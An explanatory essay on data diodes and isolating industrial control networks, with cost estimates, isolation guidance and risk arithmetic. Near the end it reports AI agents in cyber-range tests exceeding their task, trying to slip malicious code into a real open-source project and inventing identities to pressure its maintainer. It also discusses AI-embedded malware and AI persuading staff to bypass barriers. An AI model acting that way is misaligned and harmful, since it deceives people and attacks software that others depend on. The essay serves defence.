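ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), which summarizes research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an Iran-linked group that falsified the readings shown to operators of industrial equipment. The group reached its targets' controllers over the internet, so a proper one-way barrier would have blocked that attack. The barrier would not stop an intruder from altering a copy of the readings after the diode has delivered it to the business network.

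Bad information can do great harm even without an attacker. On 14 August 2003, seven months after Slammer reached Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's control room failed to notice that its power lines were going out of service, because its alarm software had stopped working and the operators didn't know. One of them said, in a transcript that Markey quoted in his letter, "We have no clue. Our computer is giving us fits, too". The failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Markey suspected a worm, but the official investigation found no evidence that an attack had caused the blackout.

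An attacker may also contact the staff directly. Someone posing as the boiler's manufacturer could ask an engineer to raise a limit, load an urgent update or leave a controller's key in the program position for the weekend. AI has made convincing messages and voices easier to produce. Public accounts of this tactic working against an isolated plant are hard to find, perhaps because attackers have had easier ways in, or because managers mistake a successful deception for an error by their own staff.

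Unlike anyone outside, the operators can see readings that haven't crossed the business network. Before they act on a call about the bearing, they can check its vibration and temperature on their own screens and ring the maker back on a number they already have. These checks offer less protection if the station no longer has its own turbine specialist and relies on the maker to interpret the data. The operators would still see the correct readings, but they might not know enough to challenge the caller.

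## What does isolation cost to operate?

The barrier is often a small part of the cost of isolation. A plant that accepts nothing over its network also pays for duplicate servers, and for people to do on site what outside engineers and computers could do remotely. These costs continue as long as the barrier is in place, and owners who try to reduce them can easily weaken the barrier.

### Buying the barrier

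The parts for a home-built optical diode cost about $70, while some commercial products have sold for more than $100,000. SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department's environmental research programmes, describes a commercial diode from Fend as costing one-twentieth as much, which would be about $5,000 if the usual price is $100,000.

Light travels only one way in both cheap and expensive diodes. The extra money mostly buys ready-made software for the plant's protocols, equipment built to run for years, and support when something breaks. The $70 for a home-built diode doesn't include the two computers it needs. When Story and den Besten sent very long streams of data between Mac minis, the machines crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours. Story and den Besten expected these crashes to be an obstacle to industrial use.

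Somebody also has to check the software. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, has 1,887 lines of code, which an engineer could read in a few days. The French program lidi has 3,592 lines of its own but relies on 887,355 lines of other people's code, which a power station's engineers are unlikely to review. Buying a commercial product doesn't entirely solve this problem, because some certificates don't cover the software on either side of the fibre.

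Published costs for complete installations are scarce. The power station with the boiler would have to pay for a computer on each side of the diode, a second historian, and engineers' time to connect each protocol and check that the copy matches the original. It would also have to patch the computers and eventually replace them. These expenses could easily add up to more than the price of the diode.

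One published cost comparison comes from a test of Fend's data diode by the company and the US Army Corps of Engineers. According to SERDP-ESTCP, military sites often have to collect hard drives by hand to check whether an energy-saving project is working. That can cost thousands of dollars in travel and labour, and the data may be six months old. A diode could send the data continuously for less than the cost of one trip. But some projects would need extra equipment to convert their data, and others would produce more data than the device could carry.

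Fend helped test its own product, and the comparison is with making trips to fetch drives. A plant that already sends its data out through a firewall would save no trips by switching to a diode.

A diode can also save money by avoiding regulatory requirements. Jensen (2021), in *Why Consider Data Diodes for Substations?*, explained that many substations at WAPA, a federal power agency, had no two-way network link to the outside. Adding one to collect their data would have brought 37 more requirements under the North American grid standards. A diode that only let data out could provide the same data without triggering those requirements. Diodes are therefore most likely to save money at sites that were already isolated, and to add costs at sites that were connected.

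### Repairs, patches and missing replies

Suppose a wrong setting in the turbine's controls stops the power station. With an ordinary network link, the turbine's maker might log in and correct it within an hour. With an outward diode, the maker can see the fault but can't change anything, so an engineer may have to travel to the site. If the station normally produces 400 megawatts and sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, an eight-hour journey costs

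400 × 50 × 8 = $160,000

in lost sales. The station saves the gas it would have burned, so the real loss is smaller, but one delay could still cost much more than a cheap diode.

The station can avoid many of these journeys by keeping spare parts and training its own staff to make repairs. That costs money every year, whether or not anything breaks.

Isolation also delays updates. Someone has to download the file outside, check it, carry it in and wait for an outage to install it. The diode makes the delay less dangerous, because an outsider can't reach the unpatched controller through it. But malware on a drive could still exploit flaws that the supplier fixed months ago.

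To compensate for the lack of replies through a data diode, engineers can send a number that goes up every second and set an alarm on the business side to sound when the count stops. Someone there then has to telephone the control room to get the fault fixed.

A diode blocks helpful commands as well as harmful ones. If a gas leak forced the operators out of the control room, a colleague at head office couldn't close the fuel valve for them. The safety system should act automatically, and a hardwired stop button at the site gate would cover some of the cases where it doesn't, but only if someone is close enough to press it.

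The owner could add a separate inbound circuit that can only trip the safety system. An attacker who took control of that circuit could shut the boiler down but couldn't raise its pressure. This is a reasonable compromise if stopping the process is safe.

Stopping the pumps at a water utility can be dangerous. In *Research-Driven Resilience*, his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Corman (2026) said that most hospitals can operate for only two to four hours after losing their water supply. A remote stop button for the pumps would give an attacker a way to cut off that supply.

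### The file that arrives on a drive

Files that can't enter over the network usually come in on a drive, so a plant's risk depends partly on how many files it needs.

Suppose the power station brings in one file a week, and each delivery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying malware that the scanner misses. The chance of at least one infection in a year is

1 − 0.999^52 ≈ 5%,

and over ten years it is about 41%. If the station cuts its deliveries to four a year, the ten-year chance falls to about 4%.

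The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an assumption, and one infected supplier could affect several deliveries. Still, fewer deliveries usually mean less risk, so an owner who installs a diode should look for files the plant can do without. For example, an operator could type in a short weather forecast from a telephone call, and the plant would need no drive for it.

### The usual workarounds

Owners who still need outside help have several ways to get it, and each gives up a different amount of protection.

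| Workaround | What it restores | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A second diode pointing inward | Regular delivery of files or commands | The guarantee that no remote command can arrive through the barrier |
| A physical switch that connects a two-way link for a set time | Remote repairs and updates by appointment | The guarantee while the link is connected, and any assurance that nothing harmful stayed behind |
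| Screens shared outward, with instructions by telephone | Expert advice during a repair | None of the one-way property, but staff may follow a harmful instruction |

NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* (2016) recommends separate inward and outward diodes where a site needs two-way communication. NCC Group, a security company that also sold data diodes, argues that two narrow routes leave less for an attacker to exploit than one ordinary connection, and that staff can monitor each more closely. It says the inward route needs strong filtering and suggests admitting only one file type, such as PDF.

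That is probably better than a firewall alone, but the plant's safety then depends on the filter. PDF is also a poor choice for a control network because it is complicated and can hide malicious code.

A timed switch keeps the link physically disconnected outside scheduled sessions. If the station connects it for two hours a week, the link is open about 1.2% of the time. The timer has to be independent of the network, because otherwise an intruder could extend the connection from a computer. An intruder who has already taken over the maker's support computer will have the same access as the maker during each session.

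Screen sharing gives up the least isolation. The manufacturer's engineer watches a live copy of the operators' screen through the outward diode and tells a technician on site by telephone what to change. No data comes back over the network, and the technician can refuse an instruction that seems wrong. This works well for changing a setting or diagnosing a fault, but a whole control program is too long to dictate, so large updates still have to be carried in on a drive.

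### Preparing to disconnect

Several governments now want operators to be able to isolate their plants in a crisis, even if they stay connected the rest of the time. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published its *CI Fortify* guidance in October 2025. Under it, Australian operators should be able to cut vital systems off from all other networks for three months while still delivering essential services. They should also be able to rebuild those systems completely, because an attacker may have got in before the operator disconnected. The directorate doesn't explain why it chose three months.

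CISA launched an American initiative under the same name in May 2026. CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation* reports that the agency had begun pilot assessments with companies it declined to name. CISA officials distinguish the plan from a traditional air gap, according to CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026). The plan is for operators to disconnect deliberately when necessary and keep operating locally, by hand if needed.

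Disconnecting the control network only when necessary spares the operator many of the daily costs of isolation. But the plant relies on its usual defences until someone disconnects the network, and that may happen too late.

CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with Australia, the FBI and other partners on 28 July. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* gives geopolitical instability and new technologies, including advanced AI, as reasons to prepare. The guidance itself, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* advice on isolating vital systems, has six steps:

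1. Identify the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver the essential service.
2. Identify the most important customers, such as military bases, and set a target for what they need, in megawatts or gallons a day.
3. Group systems by how critical they are and how exposed they are to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including those to suppliers, cloud services and other utilities.
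5. Build points where staff can physically disconnect the vital systems.
6. Write an isolation plan, test it and keep a copy on paper.

The fifth step is likely to be expensive. The agencies say that a plant can disconnect its vital systems cleanly only after separating them, so that they share no switches, routers or computers with other networks. A power station whose control network and office computers share a network switch would have to buy another switch and move the cables before it could isolate the control network.

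The isolation plan can work in stages. In the agencies' example, a fictional electricity transmission company first blocks its remote workers from the control systems, then blocks remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts all links between the control systems and other kinds of network. It then cuts the less important links to other utilities' control systems, and finally disconnects completely. The company decides before any attack what would trigger each stage.

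Some operators can't physically isolate every site, because their equipment communicates over a telephone company's network. The agencies advise them to treat that network as potentially hostile and encrypt everything that crosses it, using separate encryption devices. Encryption protects the messages, but the operator still depends on the telephone company to deliver them.

A data diode could still send readings out during isolation, but the agencies warn that a badly installed one can disrupt operations, for example by dropping the handshakes that a program requires. They tell operators to get expert advice first.

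### What stops working

An isolated control network can fail even if every controller works, because it may rely on ordinary office services. The agencies list many of these dependencies without ranking them, but losing the login service could cause trouble almost immediately. If the server that checks passwords is on the business network, engineers may be unable to log in to their workstations. Computers may also lose the service that translates names into network addresses, so programs can't find the machines they need.

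A less obvious problem is that isolated computers can't correct their clocks from a server on the business network or the internet, as many computers do. If one clock gains a second a day and another loses a second a day, they will be three minutes apart after 90 days. The boiler might run normally, but engineers who compared the two computers' logs after a fault could put events in the wrong order. A clock server inside the control network would keep the computers synchronized.

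Shared storage and computing can cause a more sudden failure. A plant server may be a program running on a large machine in the company's data centre, so disconnecting the plant from the data centre would cut it off from that server. Cloud services have the same weakness. Power Magazine mentions utilities whose control systems connect to the cloud, and those utilities would need a local replacement for any cloud function the plant can't do without.

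Isolation may also cut a system off from its backups. The agencies want operators to stop depending on outside backup services, and the Australian guidance calls for tested offline copies of firmware and settings. Even with a good copy, staff may be unable to restore a system if its software must contact a licensing server to run. The law firm Crowell advises operators to find such dependencies in advance and to review commercial arrangements that could prevent isolation or recovery.

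Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA also wants operators to ask their vendors about communications dependencies and possible workarounds. Vendors may be hard to reach once a crisis begins, because many operators will be competing for the same engineers.

The joint guidance recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal that it depends on another. Afterwards, staff have to keep checking that nobody has reconnected the networks. They also have to manage the risks that isolation creates. Updates fall behind, outsiders see less of what is happening, and the plant relies more on removable drives. The computers that scan those drives may also miss updates, which makes them less likely to recognise new malware even though the plant now depends on them more.

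### Money and staff

When networks are isolated, staff have to do by hand the work that the connection between them used to automate. Staffing one extra post day and night for three months takes 90 × 24 = 2,160 hours. A person working 40 hours a week supplies about 514 hours in that time, so each post needs slightly more than four people, before allowing for sickness or leave. Two posts need eight or nine.

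Hill (2026), who manages the water and sewer utility in Russellville, Alabama, told Congress that 26 employees run its drinking water plant and wastewater plant, with no engineers on staff. Staffing two extra posts would take about a third of those employees. Hill also said that small and rural systems make up 91% of America's roughly 50,000 community water systems.

Hiring may get harder. Corman told Congress that 57% of water operators expect to retire within ten years, and that at some utilities the superintendent is also the groundskeeper and the IT person. He also said that regulators usually control water prices tightly, which makes new investment difficult. The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities and has an interest in federal money, similarly called water utilities "historically under-resourced" in an August letter to congressional leaders (AWWA, 2026).

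Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told CSO Online that CISA's plan would need a lot of standby equipment, and that many companies wouldn't pay for it. James Winebrenner, who runs the network security company Elisity, said most operators couldn't list the outside companies they depend on. He sells products that address this kind of problem, but the undocumented modems on water controllers are some evidence for his claim.

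Staff at older utilities can often still run the equipment by hand. Wright (2026) of Idaho National Laboratory said in *Research-Driven Resilience*, testimony at the same hearing as Corman's, that this had let water utilities keep serving customers during attacks. Wright warned that modernisation could remove this ability. Corman said that some new systems don't work at all without an internet connection and that others may have no manual backup.

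Wright recommends a "Day without Automation" exercise, in which a utility works out whether it could operate if its digital systems failed. The exercise costs little and may show that a three-month plan would fail on the first day.

Corman's project at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, looks for cheap mechanical protections. One is a pressure arrestor, a device with no network connection that keeps a sudden rise in pressure from damaging pipes. It limits what an intruder can break, though it doesn't keep them out, and a small utility can run it without a cybersecurity team. Idaho has built this kind of engineering into its funding for water projects. Wright reported that 66% of the projects in one state loan programme committed to use it in 2026, rising to 85% for 2027. These are only commitments, but they suggest that utilities will adopt such protections when funding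 comes with advice.

Isolation is also harder for some industries than others. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said that an energy company can choose which customers to supply first, whereas water systems generally aren't designed to. An isolated power company could cut off a shopping centre and keep a hospital running, but a water utility may have to keep its whole network under pressure to reach the same hospital.

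### Reactors without a resident crew

Small reactors meant for remote operation face an extreme version of the staffing problem. Suppose a reactor produces 5 megawatts and runs 95% of the time. In a year it generates

5 × 8,760 × 0.95 ≈ 41,600 megawatt-hours.

If the control room of a 5-megawatt reactor needs three people at all times, the company has to employ about 15 to cover every shift. At $200,000 each, they cost $3 million a year, or about $72 per megawatt-hour. At a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the same crew would add about 36 cents per megawatt-hour.

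A company with 20 of the small reactors would need 300 operators. If 30 people in one central control room could run them all, the cost would fall to about $7 per megawatt-hour. The wages and crew sizes are invented, but they show why some developers consider remote operation essential. A strict one-way barrier would prevent it.

The company could instead design each reactor to run unattended, shut itself down if something went wrong and stay safe until a travelling crew arrived. A day's shutdown would lose 120 megawatt-hours, worth $12,000 at $100 per megawatt-hour. If each visit cost another $5,000, ten such shutdowns a year would cost $170,000, or about $4 per megawatt-hour. On these figures, the company could afford the one-way barrier but not a resident crew.

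This works only if the crew can travel quickly and the NRC accepts a reactor with no operator able to act immediately. The NRC's draft guidance asks for extra analysis of autonomous operation. Companies also hope to sell small reactors to remote mines and military bases, where a winter storm could delay the crew for a week. The customer might then need a backup generator and enough fuel to run it until the crew arrives, which would remove part of the reason for buying the reactor.

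A narrow inbound circuit could reduce the delay. It might let the central staff order a shutdown or choose among a few preset power levels, while fixed electronics on site blocked any other command. An attacker who took over the control room could then cut the output of all 20 reactors at once, a loss of 100 megawatts, but couldn't use the circuit to switch off their safety systems. The company would still have to send someone to restart each reactor after a shutdown, unless it also gave the central staff a restart command, which an attacker could use too.

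## Does a hardware barrier limit attackers however intelligent they are?

A correctly installed data diode stops every attacker on its own link, however capable, because the link gives them no way to send anything in. It does not protect the other ways into the plant, and a more capable attacker will probably be better at exploiting several of those. During 2026, AI models began to break into well-defended simulated networks without human help, so it now matters more that a diode protects only one link.

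### Why skill makes no difference on the link

In information theory, the capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which anyone could send information through it reliably. If X is the signal that the sender chooses and Y is what arrives at the other end, the capacity is

C = max I(X; Y).

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much someone learns about X by seeing Y. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing X.

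At the power station, X is anything an intruder does with the computer on the business side of the diode, and Y is anything that reaches the plant through that link. No fibre leads back to the plant, so Y doesn't depend on X. I(X; Y) is therefore zero for every choice of X, which makes the capacity zero.

An intelligent intruder would choose X better than a stupid one, but the maximum already covers every possible choice, including methods that nobody has invented yet. A firewall, by contrast, has an inward capacity above zero whenever it lets replies through, so a clever enough intruder may find a harmful message that the rules allow.

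The same reasoning covers a write-protect switch that breaks the memory chip's write circuit, though not one whose position software merely reads.

The conclusion depends on four premises:

- The device matches its description, with no light source that could shine back towards the plant.
- The installer fitted it the right way round.
- Nobody has bypassed it since, for example by adding a return fibre.
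- It is the only link between the plant's network and outside networks.

No attacker, however intelligent, can send data through a channel with zero capacity, but intelligence can help an attacker change the conditions that keep the capacity at zero. For example, an AI that persuaded a technician to fit a return fibre would turn the diode into an ordinary two-way link.

In practice, the weakest premise is probably that there is only one link. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that industrial devices often share a network segment with other company equipment. Devices on the same segment can reach each other directly. The 13% figure doesn't show how many of those plants had diodes. But if an office computer with its own internet connection shares a segment with the boiler's controller, a diode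 elsewhere in the building won't block an attack through that computer.

Another objection is that the claim of "no physical means" could be wrong, because a very intelligent attacker might notice a physical effect that the designers missed. Researchers have already sent data by heat and infrared light between machines with no network connection, and logic alone can't rule out another such effect. But it would have to begin in the receiving equipment, reach the sending equipment and change what a computer there does, and all the known inbound channels required malware to be on the inside already. An owner can reasonably worry much less about this than about a forgotten modem.

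### From one link to a whole plant

Computer scientists can state the diode's guarantee precisely as noninterference, an idea Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the other observes.

Let w be any sequence of actions, some by outsiders and some by the plant's own staff. Let purge(w) be the same sequence with every outsider's action deleted. The plant is free from outside interference if

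plant(w) = plant(purge(w)) for every w,

where plant(w) is everything the plant's equipment does after the sequence w.

If outsiders could act only on the business side of the diode, the boiler would behave the same way whether they sent ten million packets towards the plant or none.

A real outsider can also alter a control program on the supplier's computer. If a technician later loads that program, the plant behaves differently because of the outsider, and the equation fails even though the diode has worked perfectly.

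A data diode can fail to protect a plant even when there is no malware inside it. For example, an intruder could falsify a turbine's readings on the business network, leading the turbine's manufacturer to phone the control room with a mistaken warning. If the operators act on the warning, the intruder has changed what the plant does without sending any signal inwards through the fibre.

Under the Biba model, a system must not accept information from less trusted systems, whether it arrives over a wire, on a drive or in a repair manual. A diode can enforce this rule on one link, but no working plant can follow it completely, because staff need files, spare parts and advice from outside.

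### An example with invented probabilities

Suppose each of the five attack pathways gives an attacker some chance each year of getting a harmful command or program into the power station's control network. The figures below are invented, and the calculation assumes the pathways are independent. The stronger attacker is five times as likely to succeed by each pathway.

| Route | Ordinary attacker | Stronger attacker |
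|---|---|---|
| Wired links | 10% | 50% |
| Portable media | 2% | 10% |
| Supply chain | 1% | 5% |
| Wireless links | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Physical access | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| **At least one route, no diode** | **13.6%** | **59.4%** |
| **At least one route, diode closes the wired route** | **3.9%** | **18.7%** |

To get the totals, multiply the chances that each route fails and subtract the result from one. For the ordinary attacker without a diode, that is

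1 − (0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995) ≈ 13.6%.

With the diode, the wired route drops out:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995) ≈ 3.9%.

The diode cuts the risk of a successful attack by about 10 percentage points against the ordinary attacker and about 41 against the stronger one, so its benefit grows as attackers improve. With the diode, the risk through the wired route stays at zero however large the multiplier is, but the risk through the other four routes grows. A successful attack is more likely when the stronger attacker targets the station with a diode (18.7%) than when the ordinary attacker targets the station without one (13.6%).

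The independence assumption can overstate the diode's benefit, because an attacker who finds the wired route closed may put more effort into infected drives. If that extra effort doubled the stronger attacker's chance of succeeding with portable media to 20%, the total chance of success with the diode would rise from 18.7% to 27.8%.

The table's figures also depend on the four premises being true. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the station has a forgotten two-way connection that is as easy to attack as the original link. The wired route then contributes 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, for the ordinary attacker and 2.5% for the stronger one. The totals rise only slightly, to 4.4% and 20.8%, but the wired risk now increases with the attacker's skill. The owner can reduce that risk only by looking for the forgotten connection.

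### What AI models have done in simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well AI models attack computers in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by AISI on 1 December 2026, reports results for Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

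Zero Energy belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Nobody had planted a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed Windows networks, for the offices, the administrators and the researchers. The protections included signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated computer for the most privileged administrative work.

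Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for the company's Windows systems. It had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research network's main administrator account. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

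Several conditions made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Security software ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to alarms. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems lacked patches from September onwards, and the network was small and had no real users.

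A mistake in the router's configuration let the models forge traffic that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. Specialists had built this network to be secure, but one of its boundaries failed because of a setting. An outward diode has no such setting, and there would be no fibre to carry forged traffic in.

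AISI also has a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 failed AISI's test on it in the spring of 2026, and no other model had yet succeeded, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had failed in the office part of the simulation, before it reached the industrial equipment. In May a newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That is the latest published result for Cooling Tower. The models that solved Zero Energy would probably do better.

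None of these accounts mentions a data diode or any other one-way barrier. AISI says its ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network. Such tests measure what a model can do with a working connection, so they are strong evidence against relying on firewalls and passwords but no evidence that a model can cross a diode. A more relevant test would put the target behind an outward diode, allow the attacker a single delivery of files, and measure what the delivered program achieved without further instructions.

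Some careful software defences have held against capable AI models. The AI security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test*, Lagonsin (2026) describes a test in which a model took over one deliberately exposed machine and extracted its passwords, but failed to reach any protected system. The defence was microsegmentation, which limits each machine to the few connections it needs. The account comes from Zero Networks, which sells the product.

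But owners can't rely on such results for long. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended company network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI could not say then whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Less than eight months later, two models had beaten a hardened network. Owners who rely on microsegmentation therefore need a new test for each generation of models, whereas those with a diode need to check that the return fibre is still missing.

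### Attacks over the network

AI helps most with attacks over wired links, because they are carried out entirely on computers. A data diode that only lets data out blocks these attacks on the link where it is installed.

Much of the current danger comes from ordinary mistakes. The NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, and none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Over the summer, models from four companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed and scale without much changing their goals (NCSC, 2026, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*).

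An AI attacker's speed and scale make it riskier to assume that the diode is the only link. A forgotten modem at a small waterworks might once have gone unnoticed for years because no skilled attacker had time to look for it. An AI can search for thousands of such modems and try each one with little effort. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

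### Flaws in the gateway's software

A unidirectional gateway has computers on both sides of its diode, and AI is getting better at finding flaws in the kind of software they run. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview helped to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, whereas earlier tests with a Claude Opus model found 22. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

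The attacker still couldn't send a command to the boiler through the power station's gateway, however many flaws such a model found in the gateway's business-side host, because the host has no return fibre and a software flaw can't add one.

An inward gateway is much more exposed, because each flaw an AI finds in the program that reads incoming data could become a route into the plant. Its inward capacity is also well above zero, so it lacks the protection that zero capacity would give.

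Gateway makers can use AI to find the same flaws before attackers do. Their advantage then depends on how quickly plants install the fixes, and many plants wait for an outage to do so.

### Malware that has to think for itself

An attacker who can't send commands through the diode could instead get a program inside that doesn't need them. Stuxnet worked this way, with every decision written in advance. Its makers needed years of work and detailed knowledge of the plant, and AI could reduce the need for both. Some of that knowledge may even come out through the outward diode, since an attacker on the business network could study months of the boiler's readings before choosing what the malware should do.

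A more worrying possibility is malware that includes an AI model and plans its attack on site. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools. If malware could do the same, its makers would not need to anticipate every detail of the plant.

At present, the plant's own computers would limit such malware. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If an engineering workstation could run a small model at 10 tokens a second, the same number of tokens would take

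73,100,000 / 10 = 7,310,000 seconds ≈ 85 days.

This comparison is rough. Computers read tokens faster than they write them, which would shorten the time, but a model small enough for a workstation would be much less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra. The strongest models run on specialised servers that few control networks contain.

The diode therefore limits the intelligence an attacker can use inside the plant, as well as their access. However much computing power the attacker can pay for outside, the malware has only what fits on the plant's machines, and nobody can send it better instructions.

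That limit will probably weaken. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Smaller models are improving too, and plants may install more powerful computers to run their own AI tools. An 85-day delay also gives little protection if nobody monitors the network. Stuxnet monitored its target for 13 days before acting and went undiscovered for much longer. But a workstation running at full load for three months would be fairly easy to notice, so an owner with a diode has good reason to keep monitoring the computers behind it.

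### Suppliers and staff

AI could also strengthen attacks through suppliers. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that AI agents in one of its tests had gone beyond their task and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the agents invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

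Neither case involved a power station. But plant software uses open-source code, and some of the programs that send files through diodes, such as lidi, rely heavily on third-party components. If an AI slipped a harmful change into one of those components, a plant might install it in a normal update.

The fake identities matter because they combined a technical attack with pressure on a person. AISI has also run large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science* in December 2025.

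As AI models become more persuasive, they will probably get better at changing what people do as well as what they believe. An AI might still struggle to talk an operator into raising a boiler's pressure limit, because the operator has a written procedure, colleagues in the room and instruments to check. A request that sounds routine, such as leaving a controller unlocked over a weekend, is more likely to succeed.

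Physical access is harder for an AI to gain. It can't enter the plant itself, but it might find and persuade someone who already has a pass. Short-range radio attacks also need equipment near the plant.

A single multiplier of five is therefore too simple. Suppose AI multiplies the ordinary attacker's chances by five for wired links and the supply chain, by three for portable media and by two for physical access, and leaves wireless unchanged. The yearly total is then 56.0% without a diode and 12.0% with one. These multipliers are guesses, but under any similar set the diode removes most of the risk, and the remaining risk is several times larger than it would be without AI.

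### The case for protection that ignores the attacker's skill

Some engineers think safety-critical plants should rely as far as possible on protections that work equally well against every attacker. Andrew Ginter, of the gateway maker Waterfall, argues for unidirectional gateways and mechanical safeguards on these grounds. He has a commercial interest in the gateways but not in the mechanical safeguards.

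The US government's Idaho National Laboratory has developed a broader version of the idea called cyber-informed engineering. Engineers who use it consider cyberattacks from the start of a design and look for physical ways to prevent the worst results. In one form of the method, they first choose the few events the organisation could least tolerate. They then trace which equipment could cause those events, work out how an attacker would use it, and change the design so that the attack fails or does less damage.

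The worst thing that can happen to the boiler is a burst, which a spring-loaded relief valve can prevent. When the steam pushes harder than the spring, the valve opens and steam escapes. The valve has no processor, so even an intruder who controls every computer in the station can't order it to stay shut.

The valve is useful because it doesn't depend on the diode's premises. Suppose the stronger attacker gets in with the 18.7% probability from the first example and always tries to burst the boiler, and that the valve fails to open once in 100 times. If nothing else stops the attack, the yearly chance of a burst is

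0.187 × 0.01 ≈ 0.19%.

Without a diode, the risk would be about 0.59%. Even an attacker certain to get in every year could raise it only to 1%, as long as nobody tampered with the valve. A firewall can't provide such a limit, because its failure rate depends on who is attacking it.

This approach also spares the owner some guesswork. The valve's designer needs to know the boiler's pressure and steam flow, but not how capable the attacker in the regulator's design basis threat should be. The American reactor requirements that the NRC cites in its June 2026 draft guide also favour solving security problems through the design.

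Physical safeguards protect only against the events they were designed for. The relief valve won't stop the turbine from running without oil or an intruder from shutting the station down in January. It also needs inspection, because a corroded valve may stick. Some harmful events have no simple mechanical remedy. A water utility can fit a device that limits pressure surges, but one that keeps the pumps running against an intruder's orders would be harder to build.

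### The case against trusting the barrier

The opposing concern is that owners who believe a barrier is unbeatable may neglect the routes it doesn't cover. Eric Byres made this complaint about air gaps, and the NRC has warned that a data diode alone does not provide adequate protection. Neither disputes that the hardware physically blocks the routes it does cover.

In the first example, the diode cut the ordinary attacker's yearly chance of success from 13.6% to 3.9%. The owner could lose that benefit by becoming careless, for instance by no longer scanning drives, leaving cabinets unlocked and letting contractors connect their own laptops. If the chance of success through each of the other four routes rose to about 3.5 times its original value, the total would return to roughly 13.6%.

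Rules can encourage this. The North American grid standards, for example, exempt some sites from monitoring their internal traffic if they use diodes that only let data out. Yet monitoring may still work fairly well against AI. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks, close to its predecessor's 51%, although it was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws.

There is little evidence that diodes make owners careless. In the known failures, air gaps and firewalls had weaknesses their owners hadn't noticed, but that doesn't establish that the barrier caused the neglect. A diode could even have the opposite effect, because an owner who has spent months tracing cables to install one may know the network better and discover a few old modems.

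Few of the critics would remove a working diode, so the two camps mostly disagree about what to do next. In the example, adding a second diode behind the first would leave the ordinary attacker's chance at 3.9%, because the wired route is already at zero. Halving the risk from portable media would reduce it to 3.0%. Against an attacker five times as strong, the same improvement would cut the total from 18.7% to 14.2%, assuming the better controls work equally well against that attacker. This assumption is doubtful for a virus scanner, which may not recognise malware newly written by an AI. It is safer for measures such as blocking ports or removing the need to bring in drives.
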